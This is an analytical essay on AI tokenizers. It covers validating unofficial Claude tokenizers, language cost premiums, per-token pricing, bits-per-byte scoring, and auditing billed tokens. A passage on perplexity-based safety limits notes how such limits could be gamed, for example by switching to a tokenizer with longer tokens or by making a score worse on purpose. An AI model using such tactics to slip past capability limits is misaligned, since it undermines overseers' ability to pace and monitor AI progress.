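Even a proper test of this kind could not have shown that the files were genuine. Qtok measures the make-up of a vocabulary, such as the share of tokens that begin a word or come from inside one. Official tokenizers vary so much on these measures that almost any plausible file would look normal. For example, tokens made of a space and letters are 34 percent of the vocabulary in Alibaba's Qwen and 61 percent in the open-weight model Falcon.

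Different tokenizers can also have very similar profiles. In both Llama 2 and Mistral, about half of the tokens begin a word and just under two-fifths come from inside one. Yet the tokenizers of their size, with about 32,000 tokens each, share only 23,957 tokens, so roughly a quarter of each vocabulary differs. Qtok's measures also ignore the merge list and the splitting rules, which affect how a tokenizer divides a text.

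A useful test compares the file with the model it is supposed to belong to. This was easy for GPT-4o because its official tokenizer was already public. By the end of May 2024, the sample code for OpenAI's *tiktoken* loaded GPT-4o's tokenizer by name, and OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* identifies it as o200k_base. In the forum thread *What's the new tokenization algorithm for gpt-4o?*, a user posted the address of the file on OpenAI's server. Chelombitko and colleagues, writing in September 2024, could have compared their community copy with the original. Such copies need checking because converting a tokenizer to another format can introduce errors. According to *Changelog for tiktoken-1.0.3*, the Haskell port once assumed that token numbers have no gaps, but some of OpenAI's encodings do have gaps.

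The Claude file was for the wrong model. Its name includes "claude-v1", but Anthropic had released Claude 3 six months earlier and warned that the old tokenizer was no longer accurate. Chelombitko and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help edit the paper. The token-counting endpoint didn't exist yet, but they could have sent that model a few texts and compared the token usage in its responses with the file's counts.

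It is unclear which file the paper used for Grok. The reference names the Grok-1 tokenizer but links to an English–Finnish translation model, which may be just a citation error. This doesn't affect the paper's main results, which come from the 13 official tokenizers.

A later study, *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026), avoided most of these problems. It measured how many characters of text fit into a token, which requires only total counts. For Claude's figures, it cites Google Cloud's counting service instead of an unofficial tokenizer file. Where it shows how Claude splits a word, it labels the result as an estimate.

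Even so, Roberts and colleagues report nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Claude in their text but show eight in their figure. They don't explain the difference, but a one-token error in the message frame would be enough to cause it. In their main samples, which have at least 1,000 characters each, such an error would change the result by well under 1 percent for English, but it matters much more for a single word.

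Roberts and colleagues treat Claude 3 to Claude 4.5 as having one tokenizer, which agrees with Land's measurements. Anthropic changed the tokenizer three months after their paper.

### The new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026). Anthropic told customers that the model's new tokenizer could produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same input, depending on the type of content.

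Outsiders soon found larger increases. Willison counted the tokens in the Opus 4.7 system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, and got 5,039 for Opus 4.6 and 7,335 for Opus 4.7, or 1.46 times as many. Another test, summarised by the programming news site daily.dev, found that token counts rose by a factor of 1.29 to 1.47 for English and code but only 1.01 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The software company Playcode sent one text to several models and was billed for 2,541 input tokens on Opus 4.6 and 3,191 on each of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5. The matching counts fit Anthropic's statement that the later models use the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7.

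Runs of a single repeated letter show how much the change depends on the text. The old tokenizer grouped x's in fours and the new one makes each x a separate token, but *New Claude tokenizer notes* reports that both group c's in twos.

| Text | New count divided by old count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The letter x, repeated | about 4 | *New Claude tokenizer notes* |
| Opus 4.7 system prompt | 1.46 | Willison |
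| English and code | 1.29 to 1.47 | daily.dev |
| Playcode's test text | 1.26 | Playcode |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.01 | daily.dev |
| The letter c, repeated | about 1 | *New Claude tokenizer notes* |

A researcher therefore cannot update old counts by multiplying them all by 1.3. Suppose a document had 1,000 tokens in English and 1,400 in Chinese with the old tokenizer. If the English count rises by a factor of 1.4 and the Chinese count by 1.01, the new totals are 1,400 and 1,414. In this example, a study of Opus 4.7 that used a copy of the old tokenizer would report that the Chinese version needs 40 percent more tokens than the English, when it needs only 1 percent more.

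Token counts can rise for reasons other than a new tokenizer. Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort settings, which increases the number of output tokens. Willison found that one large image took 3.01 times as many tokens as before, but Opus 4.7 also accepts images at a higher resolution, which may explain the increase. A test of the tokenizer should therefore count the tokens in plain-text input.

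OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* tried to separate the effect of the new tokenizer from the effects of other changes in usage. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers, compared Anthropic's token counts for each model with counts from its own tokenizer. The ratio of Anthropic's counts to OpenRouter's rose by 32 to 45 percent with Opus 4.7. Longer answers alone would not change this ratio much, because both counts would rise. But the two models did not receive the same texts, so a change in what customers sent could account for part of the increase.

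A tool can also support the right tokenizer but use the wrong one by default. Land's *ctok* uses the tokenizer from before Opus 4.7 unless the user specifies a version. A researcher who studies Fable 5 and forgets this setting would not notice the mistake by testing "hello, world", because both tokenizers give the same token count. For longer English texts, the counts would be about 22 to 32 percent too low, based on the increases daily.dev reports.

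### Good averages and bad errors

Anthropic allows that its old tokenizer can serve as a "very rough approximation" for Claude 3 and later models. How rough depends on the text. Schoemaker's benchmark for Haiku 4.5 had ten texts in each of 12 categories. It covered bpe-lite, the patched copy of the old Claude file, and ai-tokenizer, another package whose Claude vocabulary seems to date from Claude 1 or 2. These are the average errors for nine of the categories:

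| Category | bpe-lite | ai-tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Web and email addresses | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Structured data, such as tables | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| Python code | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| English prose | 5.5% | 7.1% |
| Numbers | 7.3% | 23.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| Symbols | 17.6% | 23.2% |
| Emoji | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 26.1% | 28.8% |

ai-tokenizer's documentation lists an accuracy of 97 to 99 percent for Claude. In Schoemaker's benchmark, only 37.7 percent of the package's counts were within 10 percent of the real ones. Both figures could be correct, because the package's developers tested it on random texts of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens, whereas Schoemaker deliberately included many difficult texts.

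An unofficial tokenizer's total for a long text can be nearly right even when its counts for difficult passages are far off, because those passages may be too short to affect the total much. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens includes 300 tokens of Arabic. Overcounting the Arabic by 26 percent adds 78 tokens, less than 1 percent of the total. If the tokenizer slightly undercounts the rest, the errors offset each other and the total looks even more accurate.

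Part of ai-tokenizer's problem is that its splitting rule keeps all the digits of a number together. Schoemaker believes this was right for the old Claude models, but later ones split numbers into groups of up to three digits. Ordinary prose has few long numbers, so a test on prose would hardly show the problem.

The package estimates Gemini token counts without a Gemini tokenizer, by multiplying the count from OpenAI's o200k_base by 1.08. A multiplier like this can correct the average for one collection of texts, but the relative differences between languages remain those of OpenAI's tokenizer. The choice is also odd because Google's software downloads a public tokenizer file for several Gemini models.

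Developers sometimes make an unofficial tokenizer's errors uneven on purpose. *ah-ah-ah v0.1.0*, a release note written by the AI model Claude, describes a counting tool that uses an extended version of ctoc's vocabulary. Most of the tool's 38,360 tokens contain only ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation). The tool comes within two tokens of the real count for ASCII text and code, but overcounts emoji by 30 to 40 percent and Chinese, Japanese and Korean by 50 to 80 percent.

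The tool overcounts because it treats each byte of a character missing from its vocabulary as a token. A common Chinese character has three bytes in UTF-8, so if Claude has a token for the character and the tool doesn't, the tool counts three tokens instead of one. According to Claude's release note, this is the safe direction for a tool meant to warn developers before a prompt becomes too long for the model. Overcounting wastes some space, but it avoids the failed requests that undercounting can cause.

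The same choice would invalidate an audit that compares languages. Suppose an English text and its Chinese translation each have 1,000 tokens in Claude. The tool would count about 1,000 tokens for the English and 1,500 to 1,800 for the Chinese. An auditor would conclude that Chinese speakers pay at least 50 percent more for the same content, when they pay the same.

The figure of two tokens for ASCII text also needs some caution, because the developer's tests sent texts through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which adds roughly 574 tokens to each request. The tests subtract this amount before comparing the counts, so any change in it would look like a tokenizer error. A change of two or three tokens would be as large as the claimed margin of error. Using Anthropic's counting endpoint would have avoided the problem.

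### Capital letters and the wrong explanation

*Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* says ctoc makes large errors on words in capitals, such as "STRATEGY", because its vocabulary lacks some word pieces. The paper suggests searching inside such words for the correct splits.

Anthropic's own research better fits Land's explanation that the tokenizer marks capitals separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model completes the acronym of an invented organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continued with "DAG". The tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token, so the word token the model produced was "dag" in lower case. The paper writes it in capitals only for readability.

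This example seems to come from a small 18-layer research model, so it is weak evidence about the Claude models that customers use. But kb.iter.ca's *Capitalization tokens* (2025) quotes another Anthropic paper, which says that Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer has two capitalization tokens and shows them as ↑ and ⇪. Ameisen and colleagues use the same symbols, but not every time. One of their examples has ⇪ before the acronym PGDA, and another has no symbol before SDA.

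kb.iter.ca also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet by asking it to repeat the phrase "ethylene glycol diacrylate" and then write its acronym in brackets. With a limit of 11 tokens, the answer stopped after the opening bracket. With a limit of 12, the visible answer was the same. The twelfth token therefore added no visible text, which is what one would expect from a marker that puts the next letters in capitals. This is only one phrase, but the result doesn't depend on how Anthropic draws tokens in its papers.

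If "STRATEGY" consists of a capitals marker and "strategy", the token boundary comes before the first letter, not at any of the seven places between letters. The search that ctoc's developer suggested would then be for capitalised pieces that may not exist. Adding "STRATEGY" to ctoc's list as a two-token entry would correct the count for that word but not for other unfamiliar words in capitals, so ctoc would still overcount the tokens in a legal contract or database program with many such words.

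### Equal counts and different boundaries

ctoc's boundary test, which reports a boundary wherever the counts for two parts of a text add up to the count for the whole, can be wrong even for an ordinary BPE tokenizer with no hidden markers.

Take a tokenizer with five tokens, A, B, C, AB and BC, and two joins. It joins A and B first, then B and C. For the text ABC, the first rule produces AB and C. The second rule has nothing left to join, so the text has two tokens, with the boundary after B. On its own, however, BC becomes one token. This gives:

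count(A) + count(BC) = 1 + 1 = 2 = count(ABC)

| Cut | Tokens in the two parts | Tokens in ABC | Test reports a boundary? | Real boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | 1 + 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| After B | 1 + 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The test reports two boundaries in a text that has only one, and the first is in the middle of the token AB.

For ordinary BPE, the test can still rule out a boundary when the counts don't add up. No join crosses a real boundary, so the tokenizer makes the same joins on each side whether it encodes the parts together or separately, and the counts must add up. This assumes that the splitting rules don't treat a piece differently because of the text next to it. For Claude, the word markers that Land describes may break this use of the test as well.

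ctok's method of finding the fewest tokens has the same difficulty. AB+C and A+BC both have two tokens, so the count gives no reason to choose between them. When there is a tie, *ctok* shows the version with the longest first token. This is a convention for displaying tokens. The measurements behind ctok's vocabulary show that a piece can count as one token, but they don't settle ties.

The number of ties grows quickly. If every group of one to three digits is a token, a 40-digit number needs at least 14 tokens. Fourteen groups of three would hold 42 digits, so the groups must be two digits short in total. Either one group is two digits short (14 ways) or two groups are one digit short each (91 ways). There are therefore 105 ways to cut the number into 14 tokens, including grouping from the left and grouping from the right.

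Uncertainty about token boundaries matters for research on arithmetic, spelling or watermarks, where the boundaries affect the result. Researchers can sometimes address this by repeating the analysis with each plausible way of splitting the text. If a finding about arithmetic holds whether digits are grouped from the left or the right, researchers don't need to know which of those rules the tokenizer uses. If it holds for only one, the finding depends on a guess about the tokenizer.

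### How to validate an unofficial tokenizer

Researchers who need only totals for a current Claude model, and who may send their texts to Anthropic, can use the counting endpoint instead. It can handle large collections. *New Claude tokenizer notes* reports that it accepted requests of up to about 30 million tokens in April 2026. An unofficial tokenizer is still useful for confidential texts, for work without an internet connection, and for old models that the provider no longer offers. A study that uses one should check and report five things:

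1. Provenance: Look for an official tokenizer first. If there is none, record who made the unofficial one, how they obtained it, and the version and hash of the file. ctok publishes hashes with its vocabulary files, and the Python package registry verifies who published each release. These checks can detect an altered copy, but they don't show that the tokenizer matches Claude.

2. Model version: Give the exact name of the model and make sure that the tool is set to the right tokenizer. For Claude, a row of 1,000 x's is a quick test. It should produce about 1,000 tokens for Opus 4.7 and later models, and about 250 for Claude 3 to Opus 4.6.

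3. Held-out texts: Take random samples from the study's own material, separately for each script and type of text, and compare the tool's counts with the provider's. If the provider has no counting endpoint, use the input token counts from paid requests. None of the texts should have helped to build or adjust the tool. Ten per category are too few, because even if all ten match, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 matches, the limit is about 3 percent. At the speed that ctoc's developer achieved, 100 texts in each of 12 categories would take about four minutes.

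4. Error by category: Report overcounts and undercounts separately for each category, as well as the largest error. Then compare the errors with the size of the study's finding. If a tool overcounts Arabic by 26 percent and English by 5 percent, it will report 20 percent more tokens for Arabic even when the real counts are equal. A finding of that size would be worthless.

5. Date of the last check: Test the tool when collecting the data and again before publication. Schoemaker saved the endpoint's counts in a file so that others can repeat the benchmark offline. That makes the result easy to reproduce, but saved counts cannot reveal that a provider has since changed something. Each check therefore needs fresh counts for at least a few texts. Playcode did this in September 2026, when it sent the same text to newer Claude models. For Opus 5.5, fresh counts would reveal two extra tokens that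 ctok doesn't yet include.

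## Can models be compared fairly across languages, prices and scores without their tokenizers?

To compare languages and input prices fairly, an auditor needs only token counts for the same text. A token count is also enough to make text-prediction scores comparable, but the provider has to supply the scores. OpenAI calculated its latest scores on private code, so outsiders cannot count the tokens. An auditor needs the tokenizer file only to study how words are split into tokens.

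### What a language costs

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word in a language. In OpenAI's o200k_base, English has a fertility of 1.22 and Yoruba 2.26. High fertility makes a language more expensive to use, makes answers slower to generate, and reduces the number of words that fit into the context window.

Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages with 11 tokenizers whose files are available. The main source was FLORES-200+, a collection of sentences professionally translated into many languages, so the content is the same in each. For every language and tokenizer, Somide divided total tokens by total words, then divided the result by the figure for English. Somide calls this ratio the premium. For Yoruba it is 2.26 ÷ 1.22, or 1.85.

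| Language | Tokens per word, o200k_base | Premium, o200k_base | Premium, cl100k_base | Premium, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 9.68 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | 10.86 | 8.92 | 8.82 | 8.73 |

Every African language had a premium above 1 with every tokenizer. Script made the largest difference. Bambara had a premium of 1.98 in Latin script but 8.92 in N'Ko, a West African script. When a vocabulary has few tokens for a script, the tokenizer splits words into very short pieces, sometimes single bytes.

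The table also shows that a better vocabulary can remove much of the premium. Gemma 4's figure for Amharic is about a third of o200k_base's. Meta also reduced the premium between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, when it enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and used more multilingual text. The average premium for Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.26 to 3.24.

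Somide checked the results on two other collections. The premiums on SIB-200 correlated at 0.9998 with those on FLORES-200+, but this is weak confirmation because SIB-200 is built on FLORES. A correlation of 0.998 on news articles in 12 languages is better evidence.

Somide describes the premium as the number of tokens that speakers pay for relative to English speakers expressing the same meaning, but the formula compares tokens per word. Languages need different numbers of words to say the same thing. In Zulu, for example, "I love you" is one word, "ngiyakuthanda". Suppose an English sentence has 20 words and its Zulu translation has 14. At Somide's fertilities of 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.75 for Zulu, the English has about 24 tokens and the Zulu about 39, or 1.6 times as many, but the premium would be 2.26.

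The same problem affects Somide's cost estimates. For a service that handles a million requests a month on GPT-5, the estimate is $182,669 a year in English and $1,345,279 in Amharic. Both figures assume 1,000 words per request, although they were meant to price the same content. Amharic attaches some prepositions and articles to neighboring words, so it needs fewer words for the same content, and the real gap is probably smaller, though still large.

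The solution is to divide the translation's total token count by that of the English original. In *TokEval*, a library of measures for evaluating tokenizers, Meister (2026) similarly recommends dividing token counts for translated texts by the number of lines, because each line has the same content in every language. Somide's token counts would be enough for this calculation.

Counts from an endpoint would too. Somide's list of tokenizers includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the results cover only the other 11 because the endpoints don't show how words are split. Somide is inconsistent about the two models' role. One passage includes them in the fertility and cost analyses, while another describes them as spot checks that don't affect the main findings.

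Leaving them out makes the study easier to repeat, because a provider can change or close an endpoint while a saved file stays the same. But it also omits a major closed model family from a study of what African businesses pay, which needs only total token counts. An auditor could send all the English sentences in one message and all the Amharic sentences in another, then compare the counts. One long message is better than many short ones because the message frame adds tokens to each message and distorts the ratio. If a sentence has 25 tokens in English and 50 in translation, the true ratio is 2, but Sonnet 4.6's 7-token frame raises the totals to 32 and 57, a ratio of only 1.8.

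Token counts can give some idea of how well a vocabulary covers a script. An Amharic letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, so if a letter on its own adds three tokens, the tokenizer is probably splitting it into bytes. Counts cannot show whether a tokenizer splits "ngiyakuthanda" between its meaningful parts, so Somide was right to exclude Claude from that analysis. This limit does not apply to Gemini 3.5 Flash, because Google's own software can list its tokens.

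### Why prices per token mislead

Providers quote prices per million tokens, but a million tokens can hold very different amounts of text. Somide's estimates include a good example of this. At the June 2026 prices in the study, GPT-3.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Gemma 4 costs $0.39 and $0.97. For equal amounts of input and output, GPT-3.5 is 1.47 times as expensive per token. These are the annual costs for the same service, with a million requests a month:

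| Language | GPT-3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-3.5 cost divided by Gemma 4 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $29,600 | $20,100 | 1.5 |
| Hausa | $51,400 | $30,200 | 1.7 |
| Yoruba | $75,400 | $41,600 | 1.8 |
| Amharic | $286,100 | $49,500 | 5.8 |
| Bambara in N'Ko script | $260,900 | $175,000 | 1.5 |

The price list is a good guide to the difference for English, but it badly underestimates it for Amharic. Each row compares two tokenizers on the same text, so the problem with word counts doesn't arise.

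A model with a lower price per token can still cost more to use. If GPT-3.5's prices fell by half, it would be cheaper than Gemma 4 per token, and also cheaper for English, at $14,800 against $20,100. But for Amharic it would cost $143,050, nearly three times as much as Gemma 4.

Somide's account of such savings has a small error. Amharic costs 27 times as much on GPT-5 as on Gemma 4, which Somide explains as a factor of 3 from the tokenizer and 6.4 from the price. Those factors multiply to only about 19, because 6.4 is the ratio of the input prices alone. Half of the tokens in this example are output, for which the price gap is larger. With both prices included, the price factor is 9.2, and 3 times 9.2 is about 27.

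Customers can compare input costs across closed models by sending a typical file of their own to each provider's counting endpoint and multiplying the token count by the input price. They have to repeat this when a provider changes its tokenizer, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, because the cost of the same input can change even if the price per token doesn't.

Output is harder to compare. Somide assumes that every model's output is as long as its input, but one model may give a longer answer than another, and hidden reasoning tokens add to the bill. An auditor can send the visible answers to a counting endpoint, but not the hidden reasoning. For tasks with a clear result, such as fixing a bug, the most useful figure is the total charge per successful task, provided that the bill is accurate. This figure reflects the combined effect of the tokenizer, the length of the answer and the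 hidden reasoning, so the auditor doesn't need to separate them.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

A test score such as the percentage of correct answers needs correcting for the tokenizer only if the test limits each model to the same number of tokens. Scores that measure how well a model predicts text also need this correction.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its predictions are usually scored by log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains this score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all the tokens in a text, and lower is better.

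Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the model gave a token a probability of one in four, the loss for that token is 2 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss, so an average of 2 bits means a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

Since this is an average per token, it depends on how long the tokens are. Bits per byte removes this dependence by dividing the total loss by the size of the text:

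bits per byte = (number of tokens × average bits per token) ÷ number of bytes

Take two models tested on the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 300 |
| Average bits per token | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Perplexity per token | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Total bits | 400 | 420 |
| Bits per byte | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Model B has the lower perplexity, but model A predicts the text better. B's average is lower because its tokens are shorter and more of them are easy to predict, such as "izer" after "token" in "tokenizer".

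Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that the total is the smallest size to which a program could compress the text using the model's predictions, and that real programs come within a couple of bits of that size for long texts. A program could compress the 1,000 bytes to 50 bytes using model A's predictions and to 52.5 using model B's.

The formula slightly overstates the loss, because it counts only one way of splitting the text into tokens, and a model also gives some probability to others. This usually matters much less than the difference in token length. The formula needs only the number of tokens, not their boundaries, so someone who knows a closed model's loss per token on a public text can use the counting endpoint to convert it to bits per byte.

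### Perplexity as a limit on AI

This conversion became relevant to AI policy in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should use it to compare their models and inform common safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hoped companies could agree on common limits.

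Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal as a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI's behaviour. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve.

A limit per token could stop the wrong model. If companies agreed not to train models below 1.5 bits per token, the limit would stop model B in the example above, at 1.4, and allow the stronger model A, at 2.0. A limit of 0.41 bits per byte would instead stop A and allow B. A company could also train a stronger model while staying within a per-token limit by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens.

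The same issue affects how to read the published curves. OpenAI reported the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

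The same code has the same number of bytes for every model, but the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for OpenAI's switch from cl100k_base in GPT-4 to o200k_base in GPT-4o. Raschka describes the chart's score as an average per token, which would not correct for the switch.

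Without a correction, the flat part of the curve could hide some progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Suppose o200k_base cuts the test code into 10 percent fewer tokens than cl100k_base. If the two models had the same loss per token, GPT-5.2 would need 10 percent fewer bits for the same code, so it would be better at predicting it.

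The later acceleration is harder to explain this way because, according to Mowshowitz, it began with GPT-5.3, and the GPT-5 series uses the same published tokenizer as GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses, so the question is still open for those models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

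For Anthropic, the correction could be larger. Its newer tokenizer produces roughly 30 percent more tokens from the same text. A model that predicted the text equally well with both tokenizers would have a 23 percent lower loss per token with the new one, because the same total loss is spread over more tokens (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77). On an uncorrected curve, this drop would look like a sudden advance. Mowshowitz suggests that scores don't have to be comparable between companies at first, because the trend within each model family matters most. That works only if the tokenizer stays the same or the company corrects for the change.

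Outsiders cannot correct OpenAI's curve because they don't have the code it used. OpenAI could solve this by publishing the number of tokens and bytes in its test set for each model, which would reveal very little about the code. Companies could also report losses on a public text written after they finished training their models, so that no model has already learned it. Anyone could then count the tokens and convert the figures. They would still have to trust the reported losses, because calculating them requires the probability the raw pretrained model gives each token, and companies normally sell access only to models that have had further training.

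With open-weight models, outsiders can do the whole calculation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov calculated tokenizer-corrected log-perplexity for 19 such models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and published the code. The nine datasets covered web text, code and other material, all newer than the models' training data. Results on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, which is some evidence against the criticism that OpenAI's curve is misleading because newer models train on more code.

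Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI progress by comparing each model's perplexity and release date with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general ability. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, versus 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress (uncertainty range: 35 to 75 percent of the current speed). Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into later training.

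Measuring per byte doesn't solve every problem with such a limit. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. A company could look for subtler ways to make its score worse. Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan adds that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.

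### Do tokenizer statistics predict quality?

A language that takes more tokens costs more to use, but the model isn't necessarily worse at it. Somide compared the token premiums for 15 African languages with GPT-4o's average accuracy on three tests and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic had a premium of 7.36 and an accuracy of 59 percent, while Wolof had a premium of only 1.52 but an accuracy of 37 percent. Somide attributes accuracy mostly to how much text in the language the model saw in training.

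Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.54. The data also don't support Somide's further conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokenizer without a predictable loss of quality, because all 15 results come from one model with one tokenizer. Switching tokenizers means switching models, and the new model could be better or worse for many other reasons.

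To address this problem, Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenizers. The tokenizers varied in the text used to build them, the rules for splitting text before encoding, and the algorithm. Meister measured each model's bits per byte and its accuracy on language, mathematics and programming tests.

Information-theoretic measures, such as how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, best predicted bits per byte. Their rank correlation with it was as strong as 0.80, where 1 would mean that the measure ranked the models in exactly the same order. Task accuracy was more closely related to how the tokenizer handled digits and line breaks.

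Earlier research had mixed results, partly because it relied on a few general measures. Meister cites one study in which fertility didn't reliably predict performance and another in which using fewer tokens didn't reliably improve it. The way a tokenizer splits numbers seems to matter more. *Tokenization counts* found that this alone changed mathematics accuracy by about 20 percent.

These findings are more useful to a company choosing a tokenizer than to an auditor comparing finished models. Commercial models also differ in size, training data and later training, and those differences could easily outweigh the tokenizer's effect.

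An auditor who has only token counts also can't calculate most of the relevant statistics. Counts are enough for fertility, average bytes per token, and TokEval's measure of inequality between languages, but measuring how evenly a text uses the vocabulary requires knowing which tokens appear in it.

The same goes for digits. TokEval compares a tokenizer's cuts with groups of three digits from the right, as in 1,234,567. For this number, a tokenizer that groups from the right gets a perfect score, while one that groups from the left (123|456|7) scores zero. Claude's token counts fit either rule, so outsiders cannot tell which score its tokenizer would get.

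## Can customers check how many tokens they are billed for?

Customers can check their input token count fairly well if the provider has published its tokenizer. A tokenizer gives only an approximate count of visible output tokens, because a model can write the same text with different tokens. Customers have to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning tokens, which can make up most of the bill.

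Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, reproduce a usage record that contains all three. It comes from a request to OpenAI's o4-mini to solve a short mathematics problem:

| Part of the bill | Tokens | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 130 | The full text |
| Visible answer | 326 | The full text |
| Hidden reasoning | 2,624 | The number of tokens, sometimes with a summary |

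Hidden reasoning was 89 percent of the output that OpenAI billed.

### Input tokens

A customer can check the input count for a Claude model by sending a text to Anthropic's free counting endpoint, then sending it again as a paid request and comparing the two numbers. Playcode did this for about 8 cents in total, limiting the answers to one token to save money. The endpoint predicted 2,541 input tokens for Opus 4.6 and 3,191 for Opus 4.8, and the usage records for the paid requests showed the same numbers.

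This shows only that Anthropic's two counts are consistent with each other. If the company added 5 percent to both, they would still match. An unofficial tokenizer such as Land's ctok isn't a fully independent check, because Land built it from the endpoint's counts. But it does make crude inflation less plausible, since it would be hard to add tokens arbitrarily and still have millions of counts fit a single vocabulary.

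A published tokenizer is a better check because the customer can run it without the provider. Playcode counted texts with OpenAI's o200k_base and compared the results with the usage records for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It subtracted the token count of a short request from that of a long one to cancel out the message frame, and the differences matched exactly for all three models. Its price table also marks GPT-6 Astra as verified in September 2026, which suggests that OpenAI kept the same encoding for GPT-6. The method cannot check the frame, so a customer would need another way to find out whether a provider had made it larger than necessary.

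The right number of tokens can still lead to the wrong charge. Providers often store text that they have recently processed in a cache and charge less when a customer sends it again. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, calculate the expected cost of a request as:

cost = (input tokens − cached tokens) × input price + cached tokens × cache price + output tokens × output price

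Suppose a request has 10,000 input tokens, of which 8,000 are in the cache. If the normal price is $5 per million tokens and the cache price is a tenth of that, the input should cost 1.4 cents, compared with 5 cents without the discount. A mistake about the cache can therefore change the bill far more than a small error in the token count, and the customer usually learns the number of cached tokens only from the provider.

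Lin and colleagues used this formula to audit ten commercial gateways, companies that sell access to many providers' models through one service with a single bill. They counted tokens on their own computers, compared their counts with the gateways' reports, and found inaccurate billing as well as prices that differed from the advertised ones. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites billing deviations of up to 62.8 percent in audits of gateways.

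Anthropic's endpoint is more useful for checking a gateway than for checking Anthropic, because the gateway's count and the endpoint's count come from different companies. If a gateway reports many more input tokens for a Claude request than the endpoint does, the customer has good reason to ask why. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the gateway adding extra instructions to every request.

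### One text, several token counts

Output is harder to check because a customer who knows the text and the tokenizer still can't tell which tokens the model generated. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers with two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". Because the customer sees only "Damascus", the provider could claim that the model wrote "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge for four tokens.

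The official tokenizer splits a word in one standard way, which is also how the word was split in the model's training data. But a model doesn't always generate a word with its standard tokens, so a provider could be reporting its token count honestly even if the count differs from the official tokenizer's.

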